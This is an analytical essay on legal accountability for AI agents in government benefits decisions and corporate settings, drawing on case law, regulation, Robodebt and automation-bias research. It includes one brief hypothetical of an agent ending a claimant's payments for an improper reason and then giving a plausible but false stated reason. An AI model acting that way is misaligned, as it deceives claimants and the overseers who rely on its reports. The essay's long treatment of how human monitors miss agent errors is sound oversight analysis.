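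British courts have long accepted that no minister could personally decide a million benefit claims. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged a wartime order requisitioning its factory, arguing that the minister, not an official, should have made the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers could not attend to every such matter personally, and that they would answer to Parliament for what their officials did, including for entrusting an important decision to somebody too junior. Illingworth, in an essay for the Bar Council, stresses that the official acts as the minister's alter ego under this principle, so the decision is the minister's own and nothing has been delegated.

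The minister's workload seems to justify using an AI agent as much as it justified using officials, and the minister can answer to Parliament for either. But in *Carltona*, Lord Greene expected ministers to choose officials senior enough for the task, and an AI agent has no rank. Sales warns against assuming that *Carltona* covers automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows delegation to a machine. He sees little difficulty when a person decides with AI's help, but much more when no human takes part in individual cases.

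In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. The section may well cover an AI agent, although its drafters were surely thinking of programs that calculated payments, because British courts treat Acts as "always speaking", which means that they can apply to later inventions. Most public bodies have no such provision. At the end of 2025, the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted that the UK had no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state.

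In 2017 the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg began using software to decide applications for social assistance without a caseworker. A journalist who wanted to know how the program made decisions went to court and obtained its source code. National agencies gained clear authority to automate decisions in 2018, when a new Administrative Procedure Act came into force. But the Local Government Act let a municipal committee delegate its decisions only to committee members and municipal employees, and software is neither. Parliament resolved the dispute over municipalities' authority in 2022 by amending the law to let them automate decisions too.

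Australian practice requires a responsible person as well as authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission new laws, requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes decisions under a statute. The statute must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. It usually does this by treating the nominated person as having made the decision. (The guidance then weakens its own rule by allowing an agency with separate legal personality to be the nominee.)

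A claimant under such a statute can name the chief executive in her court papers, though the chief executive will know nothing about her. The minister in *Carltona* also knew nothing about the claimant, but an official had considered the factory and could have told a court why the government needed it. When an AI agent decides, there may be no official who considered the case and can explain the decision.

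### Whether anyone has made a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the Office to waive the interest. The officer who handled the request discussed it with both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and sent the result without reading it. The letter agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The Office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and would waive only a small part of the interest.

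In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the tax office's letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not yet considered the waiver, so the first requirement was not met.

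Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer had acted within the Office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the case to that of an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it unread. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He also doubted the majority's view that cases like this would be rare.

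If the majority's test applied to an AI agent, nothing the agent sent out would be a decision unless a court accepted the model's computation as a mental process. The agency could then refuse to honour any generous letter, but claimants whose payments had stopped could also argue that nobody had decided to stop them. A court faced with a whole region's disability reviews would try hard to avoid this result, and it would have room to do so because the majority accepted that its general statement might not apply to every issue.

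A statute that treats a computer's decision as an officeholder's also avoids the problem. As of 2024, Australia had 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, University of Technology Sydney, 2026). But a provision about decisions might not cover a promise made by mistake in a letter. The software in *Pintarich* was only supposed to write a letter, and an AI agent that handles correspondence could make the same kind of mistaken promise.

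### Why discretion divides the legal systems

Brennan and colleagues imagine a law that pays a benefit to anyone whom a certain database lists as an Australian citizen. A computer would apply it the same way as a clerk, but faster. Other laws leave the decision-maker a choice. For example, the tax commissioner "may" waive interest, which lawyers call a discretion, and in some cases has to judge whether a waiver would be "fair and reasonable", which they call an evaluative judgement.

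Parliament has already made the choice in the database law, so anyone can check the computer's answer against the statute. When parliament grants a discretion, it leaves part of the choice to an officeholder, and there is no single correct answer to check against. The claimant's protection is that the person parliament chose, or someone acting for that person, has considered her case. Software can remove this protection in two ways. Its designers may fix the criteria in advance, which means they have made the choice for every claimant before considering any case. Or the software may weigh each case itself, in which case the choice is not made by anyone parliament gave it to.

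Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The section does not apply to an AI agent that only makes recommendations to an official. For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

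English law reaches a similar position through the rule against fettering a discretion, under which an officeholder may adopt a policy but must be willing to depart from it in an unusual case. Sales suggests that automating a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it may therefore be unlawful, and that AI might have to be limited to tasks such as flagging cases for an official. He doubts that AI is currently well suited to judging whether someone is "of good character".

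Sales worries about systems that apply rigid criteria to everyone. A language model can instead read a claimant's explanation that she missed a deadline because her father was dying, and treat her differently from someone who forgot. AI agents therefore weaken the objection that software is inflexible, but they strengthen the objection about authority, because a flexible agent makes judgements that neither the officeholder nor any approved policy has made.

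Australia has gone further than Germany in allowing automation. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, proposed to let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs even for decisions that involved exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They argued that programs should generally not exercise discretion unless this clearly benefits the person affected. According to an article from their university (UTS, 2026), the government spoke of automating low-value, routine claims with clearly defined criteria, which would not require such a broad power.

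The government responded with amendments about openness. One requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Australian Government, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The government's summaries of its amendments include no change to the power to automate discretion. Parliament had passed the new laws by late August (NDIS, 2026).

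### The European test of human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right depends on whether a human is involved, and it applies whether or not the decision requires discretion. It therefore covers a simple calculation that ends someone's benefits as well as a difficult judgement. There are exceptions, including for decisions authorised by a national law that contains suitable safeguards.

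In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off whatever their software produces. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy under Article 22 against SCHUFA, which had calculated the score and could explain it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could not avoid the article just by having an official confirm nearly everything its AI agent recommends.

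The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow most significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can comment, contest them and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement, so whether it counts depends largely on how carefully a human reviews it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data. An agency that wants an AI agent to decide disability reviews alone therefore needs either the claimant's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises such decisions.

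### What reasons are owed

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but statutes often require them to, and courts sometimes do too as a matter of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), which Sales cites, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets the minimum term of a prisoner's life sentence must show "how his mind is working". An AI agent can write an explanation in seconds, but it is technically difficult to determine whether its stated reasons are its real ones.

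For many claimants the answer to that question would make little difference. From "We received no medical evidence", the woman in the benefits case learns what the agency thinks is missing, so she can reply that she sent it and the tribunal can check whether she did. But public bodies must also use their powers for the purposes for which parliament granted them. If the agent really ended her payments because its instructions rewarded closing cases, the decision would be unlawful, and the plausible reason about medical evidence would hide that.

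Courts distrust reasons that a public body produces only after somebody has sued, because the body may have tailored them to the challenge. Sales thinks courts could in principle be more lenient with automated systems, which may have difficulty giving reasons when they make a decision. But Sales adds that courts should still look closely at later explanations when the responsible official cannot explain the result. Courts have little reason to extend this leniency to AI agents built on language models, which can write down their reasons at the time.

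Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires reasons for written decisions, but lets authorities omit them from decisions made with automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for them. This exception makes much less sense for an agent that can explain each case separately than it did for computers that printed thousands of identical notices.

EU law may entitle the claimant to a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract.

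Australia's new NDIS rules require reasons at two points when the scheme tries to recover a debt. The agency must first tell a participant that the debt exists and why, and the participant then has 28 days to respond. That response could expose a mistake before anyone has to repay. If the agency still decides to recover the money, it must explain how and why it reached that decision, according to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). By contrast, the tax office sent up to 200,000 people and their tax agents automated letters about old debts. Brennan and colleagues report that the letters gave no detail about how the debts had arisen, and that the tax office later apologised.

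### Who hears the appeal

A tribunal that hears an appeal on the merits can look at the evidence afresh and replace the agency's decision with its own. The AI agent's absence from the hearing therefore matters less, because the tribunal needs the neurologist's letter more than an account of how somebody missed it. Brennan and colleagues feared that the NDIS bill would restrict such appeals for some automated decisions. They argued that people should be able to appeal against an automated decision whenever they could appeal against the same decision made by a human.

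Judicial review is harder for the claimant. The court normally asks only whether the decision was lawful, works mainly from written evidence, and relies on the public body to be candid about the facts. In England the claimant must bring her claim promptly, and within three months at the latest. Sales doubts that this is enough time to build a case against an opaque system. He wants courts to extend the time limit more readily, and prefers that the duty of candour apply before the claim begins. He also suggests that courts might require the public body to explain how its whole system works if there are signs of a wider fault.

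He also points out that English courts have no formal procedure for examining together all the cases that depend on one algorithm. This matters for the benefits case because the agent may have made the same mistake in two hundred other cases, and a tribunal that restores one woman's payments doesn't help those people unless the agency looks for them.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

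Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that individual appeals can fail badly at correcting a general fault. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' records with their annual tax data. In many cases it averaged a person's yearly income over every fortnight and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could disprove it. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have earned income while on benefits. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. An article published by Kate Chaney MP (2026) more recently put the number of people at 450,000 or more.

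Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected the averaging method in individual cases as early as 2017. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither appealed against them nor stopped the scheme. A test case in the Federal Court led the government to concede in 2019 that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

In 2023 a Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of department, but the Public Service Commission could not punish people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate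 the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported. The government has since given that job to the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework still did not exist in September 2026, when Chaney introduced her own bill to create one, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*.

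In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 families were affected, and the government has since recognised many more. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications to check, using whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. Officials who checked the high-risk applications did not learn why the model had chosen them. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

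The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after an election held two months later. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against the tax administration.

Neither scheme used AI agents, and Robodebt's central error was simple arithmetic, so they are poor evidence of how often an AI agent would make mistakes. An agent that read each file might even have noticed that somebody had worked for only half the year. The schemes are better evidence about the people in charge. Both had ministers, senior officials, human caseworkers, and courts or tribunals that heard appeals, yet both ran for years. Naming an officeholder as responsible for an AI agent will not by itself make that person investigate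 complaints. But Australia could at least question its ministers and officials in public about who had known what, because people had made the important choices.

### AI as part of the bureaucracy

The OECD's working group says that governments are moving from AI tools that support decisions to systems that act, and its members think AI's capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. The US Defense Logistics Agency's agents are an early example of such systems. In welfare and social care, the systems that governments have disclosed mostly score people or calculate what they should receive. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that gives child welfare screeners a predicted risk score. British welfare officials use at least nine automated tools, and the public knows very little about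 six of them, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

A scoring tool can in effect make a decision if officials have to follow its result. In Australia, human assessors must accept the results of a system that assesses older people's care needs. Brennan and colleagues report that people had asked for 834 reviews by March 2026 and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating. English law allows an official to take advice but not to let the adviser dictate the decision, so a similar arrangement in England could be unlawful unless a statute authorised it.

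*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that governments can use AI widely without losing accountability if they treat it as part of the bureaucratic structure, like files, procedures and the chain of command. Nobody holds these structures responsible, although they have always shaped what officials do. AI can likewise act as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an agency while humans decide what the agency should do.

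Schmitz and Bryson start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. This works only if everyone in the chain responds to rewards and penalties. People do so reliably because they care about their freedom, income and rank. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but anyone with access can remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore reject giving AI a place in the chain of responsibility. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people have assigned it to something that cannot bear it.

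They set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

- Every decision that AI affects must have a clear and just line of human accountability. The people in that line need real discretion as well as something to lose.
- Officials must be able to verify that the system works correctly. They don't need to understand its internal workings if they can check its outputs.
- AI must not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to carry out legislation faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

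The last condition is that officials differ in their moral outlook. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, think this variety protects the public, since one caseworker may question an instruction that another would follow. An agency that replaces all its caseworkers with copies of one model loses this variety and may be less able to resist an extreme government.

Supporters of automation can reply that differences among caseworkers also cause injustice. Two people with the same illness should not get different results because one had a tired caseworker at the end of the month. Sales similarly argues that no human can check a decision against every earlier one, whereas an automated system can apply a policy consistently and without personal whims, though it may have absorbed biases from its data. British courts have increasingly recognised that people are entitled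 to have a published policy applied to them, which gives consistency some legal weight.

The reply is strongest where a clear rule exists and staff are too busy to follow it. An AI agent that always asked for missing medical evidence would be much better than a caseworker who sometimes forgot. But an agent that never asked would mishandle every similar file in the region, not just some of one caseworker's files. Such a fault should be easier to find, because the agency can search for all the cases that fit the pattern, but only if someone is looking for it.

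Schmitz and Bryson can accept most of this, since they favour using AI to apply rules. But applying rules consistently does not give an AI agent the authority to choose between competing aims. If the agency must decide whether to risk paying some people who have recovered or cutting off some who have not, an AI agent can apply either policy more evenly than its staff could. Someone whom voters can eventually remove still has to choose the policy.

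### The benefits case under each law

In the benefits case, the agency's rules required the AI agent to ask the claimant for the missing medical evidence. That step involved no discretion, so even a cautious legal system could let an AI agent take it. Deciding whether she was still too ill to work would have required an evaluative judgement, but the agent ended her payments before anyone considered that question.

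In Britain, the 1998 Act probably gives the agent's decision a legal basis, as long as an officer is responsible for operating the agent. The agency would also have to satisfy the stricter data protection rules, because information about the claimant's illness is health data. In Germany, the missing evidence would be a good reason for an official to handle the case, and section 31a would then rule out full automation. A German authority must also warn a claimant in writing and set a deadline before withdrawing her benefit for not cooperating, and the agent did neither.

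An Australian agency that used an AI agent to end a woman's payments would need a statute that authorised the agent and named someone as responsible. Without one, the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* suggests that nobody decided to end them. Swedish municipalities now have general authority to automate decisions, so a dispute with one of them would be about whether the agent had investigated her case properly. In Albania, her lawyer could cite the Constitutional Court's ruling on Diella and ask which official had decided.

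She should win her appeal under any of these laws, because the agency already had her letter and broke its own rule by not asking for it. The agency would owe her the missed payments whether or not it could explain the agent's mistake. The other claimants whose evidence was misplaced are worse off, because most of them will not appeal. Whether they receive their missed payments depends on whether the officer responsible for the agent responds to her case by searching for theirs.

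## The human supervisor who answers for the agent

When an AI agent takes over a role, the usual way to restore accountability is to name a human who answers for it. British law, for example, requires an officer to be responsible for the benefits agency's system. A tribunal or regulator then knows whom to summon, and that person's career is at stake. Whether the supervisor can also prevent mistakes depends on how much of the agent's work she sees and what she can do about it. Some laws require little more than an honest effort from her, while others specify what she must be able to do.

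### What directors and officers must oversee

Directors of a Delaware company do most of their work through other people, and they are personally liable for failing to oversee those people only in extreme cases. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying illegal kickbacks for patient referrals. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no effort to set up a system that reports problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. A shareholder who sues must show bad faith, so poor oversight alone does not make directors liable.

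In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, yet according to the complaint its board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that government inspectors regularly visited the plants and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court let the suit proceed because neither was an attempt by the board to stay informed about the company's most important risk.

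The court also said it was not examining how well a monitoring system had worked. If an insurer's AI agents settle all its claims, its directors would therefore risk liability if they never discussed the agents' errors, but would be fairly safe if they read a report on those errors every quarter, even a poor one. In *AI In The C-Suite*, Mojica imagines that Caremark's board had used an AI system that caught only 40% of possible kickbacks, and concludes that the directors might still have escaped liability.

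In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. The court held that officers must gather information about their own areas, deal with warning signs there and report upward. This carries over easily to AI agents, since the head of an insurer's claims department runs it whether people or software do the work. But she too is liable only for bad faith, so she can be held liable for ignoring a warning but not for being too busy to find it.

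Under the ruling, directors and officers may assume that employees are honest unless they have grounds for suspicion, a rule that fits AI agents badly. It is sensible for people, most of whom would be ashamed to be caught cheating and afraid of losing their jobs. But an AI agent has no job to lose, and most of its mistakes will have nothing to do with dishonesty. If a court allowed officers the same assumption about software, they could trust an agent until something went visibly wrong. It would be better to treat an agent's known error rate as a reason to check its work.

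The McDonald's suit also shows how hard the duty is to enforce. On 1 March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against the directors, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023). The claim against Fairhurst also failed. The shareholders had not first demanded that the board act, so they had to show that a demand would have been futile (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*). Because officers and directors owe the duty to the company, a policyholder whose claim an AI agent wrongly refused cannot rely on the duty.

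### Relying on a report that no person wrote

Directors cannot check everything themselves. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" if she relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection applies when she relies in good faith on information from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters she reasonably believes are within that person's expertise.

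Mojica argues that AI systems do not fit neatly into any of these categories, and notes that every case so far has concerned information that humans gathered and produced. The best argument for protecting a director who relies on an AI agent is probably that the agent's output counts as "records". A table of the claims an agent paid last quarter looks like a company record no matter who compiled it. An agent's opinion that the claims department is obeying the law is harder to cover, because the section mentions only opinions that come from people.

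A company can avoid the problem by having an officer read the agent's report and present it to the board as her own. The directors are then relying on an officer, as Section 141(e) allows. This gives the company a legal reason to keep a human between the agent and the board, even one who checks nothing. If the directors know that she forwards whatever the agent writes, a court might doubt that they relied on her in good faith. The section covers only directors, so the officer cannot use it to defend her own reliance on the agent.

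A director without this protection is not automatically liable, since a shareholder would still have to prove that she breached a duty. But she would have to defend how she used the report, including whether she asked how often the agent was wrong.

### Named managers in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager in a bank, insurer or investment firm has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine her or ban her from senior jobs if it proves she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* that the regime has never required managers to do everything personally. Using an AI agent is therefore not a breach in itself, though it does not excuse one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard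 thinks a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleague who runs IT.

This test is stricter than Delaware's. Suppose an insurer's head of claims receives monthly reports on her AI agents and never asks why the reports show almost no errors. She has a reporting system and has not consciously ignored a warning, so she would probably not be liable in Delaware. A British regulator could argue that a reasonable manager would have asked.

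What counts as reasonable for AI has been unclear, and a House of Commons committee told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July review of AI in retail finance, concluded that the overall framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. But Sheldon Mills, who led the review, told Health & Protection that the framework was designed for decisions that people make and approve, and that "AI changes this". In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay as it was, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

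The FCA has since published two sets of guidance. The first, *AI in financial services* (October 2026), collects examples of good and poor practice. The lawyer David Rundle complained that these do little to clarify what the regulator expects, in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A week later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. In it, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). So the head of claims knows that she is responsible. How many of the agents' decisions she should read depends on how many they make and whether reading them is an effective check.

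### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and those that employers use to select job applicants. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

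A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a benefits agency will not have to check every decision its AI agent makes. The Act requires people to check individual results only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm each match.

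Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) defines automation bias in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably. A benefits agency could comply with this part of the Act by warning its staff about the bias, but they may still be unable to resist it.

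### Whether people notice the machine's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safer than they are. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence, before adopting a system, that their planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review. He wrote before governments had AI agents, and his subject was tools that advise officials, such as risk scores.

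Later experiments support much of his pessimism. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 20% correctly, and even the very experienced graded only 46% correctly, missing more than half of the errors a good supervisor is supposed to catch.

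In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They gave participants the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and people did not follow the algorithm any more readily than the expert. This looks more reassuring than the earlier finding, but the two are compatible, since people can be equally bad at questioning algorithms and experts. If so, a team leader who reads an AI agent's decisions isn't necessarily worse at it than one who reads a human caseworker's, though she will have far more decisions to read.

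Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looked for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a case file differs from searching a picture, but a supervisor who has approved 49 correct decisions in a row is probably less alert for the fiftieth.

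### Twenty-four seconds

Suppose the benefits agency runs twenty AI agents, each agent closes 60 disability reviews a day, and one supervisor oversees them all. She has 1,200 cases to check in an eight-hour day, or 24 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. In that time she can see that a claimant's form arrived without medical evidence and that the agent ended the payments for that reason. She doesn't have time to check whether the agent asked for the evidence, let alone whether a neurologist's letter was misfiled under another claimant's name.

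She could instead read a random 5% of the cases, or 60 a day, which gives her eight minutes for each. If the agents make mistakes in 2% of cases, there are 24 mistakes a day, and her sample will contain 1.2 of them on average. If she notices 80% of the mistakes she reads, which is generous given the experiments above, she will catch about one a day and the other 23 will take effect.

Reading every case quickly might catch more mistakes. If she spotted just one mistake in ten by spending 24 seconds on each case, she would find more than two a day. Giving every case eight minutes would take twenty supervisors, one for each agent, and the agency would then save only the difference in cost between deciding a case and checking it.

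Sampling is much better at finding a fault that keeps recurring. Suppose six of the 24 daily mistakes have the same cause, such as agents failing to ask for missing evidence, and each has a 4% chance of being sampled and noticed. The supervisor has only a 22% chance of catching at least one of them on a given day, but a 91% chance within ten working days. By then the fault will have harmed about 60 people. Catching one mistake helps the others affected only if the supervisor recognises a pattern and doesn't just correct that one case.

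She can also choose cases by what is at stake. If 5% of the reviews end somebody's payments, that is again 60 a day, and she could spend eight minutes on each before the decision takes effect. At the same error rate she would still catch only about one mistake a day, but each one would have cost somebody their income. However, nobody would read the other 1,140 cases, where an agent might be wrongly reducing payments or continuing them to people who have recovered. A sensible agency would therefore set aside some of her day for a random sample of those.

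### Offices built for approval

Even this much supervision would be a change for many public bodies. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had real power, including vetoes, but they became involved only in response to events such as a new project or the use of a new kind of data. Once the specialists had approved a system, the agencies generally did not treat overseeing it as a continuing task.

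That arrangement suits software whose behavior stays the same from year to year. But a provider can update an AI agent's model without anyone applying for permission, and the agent can then start making a new kind of mistake. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents. According to their interviewees, this will be difficult because staff in those departments have heavy workloads and often limited digital skills, and they regard overseeing imperfect software as one more burden. Some project teams already trimmed their plans before showing them to the compliance specialists.

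Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. All six officials came from a course on AI that the lead researcher coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Agencies with less interest in AI are unlikely to be doing better.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes how the human nearest to an automated system, such as a supervisor, can take the blame for its failure even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

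One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when doing so was especially difficult.

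The law distributed blame in the same way in a later case. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers from growing complacent, as people tend to do when they watch a machine that nearly always works.

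The benefits agency's supervisor is in a weaker position than Vasquez, who could have prevented the crash by watching the road. The supervisor will miss about 23 mistakes a day however hard she works. If one of them reaches the newspapers, the agency can truthfully say that a human was overseeing the agents and missed the error. It may still have to pay the claimant, much as employers pay for their staff's mistakes, but the public will hear that one inattentive employee was to blame.

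The legal standards can make this worse. In a Delaware company, the directors and officers who decided that one person could oversee twenty agents are liable to the company only for bad faith, while the person they appointed can usually lose her job for much less. The Senior Managers Regime tends to do the opposite, because it places responsibility on people senior enough to have hired a second supervisor. That seems the better design, because a head of claims who can be held personally responsible has a reason to check whether one person can oversee that many agents before she approves the staffing plan.

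### What a named owner needs

A supervisor can reasonably answer for an agent if she understands its work, has time to examine it, can stop the agent, and is responsible for a defined part of what it does. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published some of the most detailed official advice on arranging this. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as "impractical at scale" and recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent.

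The supervisor needs to know the work as well as the software. IMDA warns that people who use AI to write programs may lack the engineering skill to judge the result. For the same reason, the supervisor of a disability agent should have decided disability cases and know that a missing letter is more often due to a mail-room problem than to the claimant's recovery. Such supervisors will become harder to find. If agents do all the casework for ten years, the agency will have no experienced caseworkers left to promote, so it may need to keep giving some cases to people.

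An organisation can protect a supervisor's time by sending her fewer and clearer requests. Tencent, one of IMDA's case studies, lets its coding agent read files without asking but requires approval before it edits them or runs commands. It also translates complicated commands into plain language so the engineer knows what she is approving. To tell whether reviewers are really checking the agent's proposals, IMDA suggests tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change them. A very low rate of changes may mean they are rubber-stamping.

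It may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. In the example above, a diligent supervisor who reads 60 random cases would find nothing to correct on almost four days in ten. The agency could check whether she is reading carefully or rubber-stamping by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If she misses most of the planted files, she needs help or a lighter load, and the agency can learn this before a claimant is harmed.

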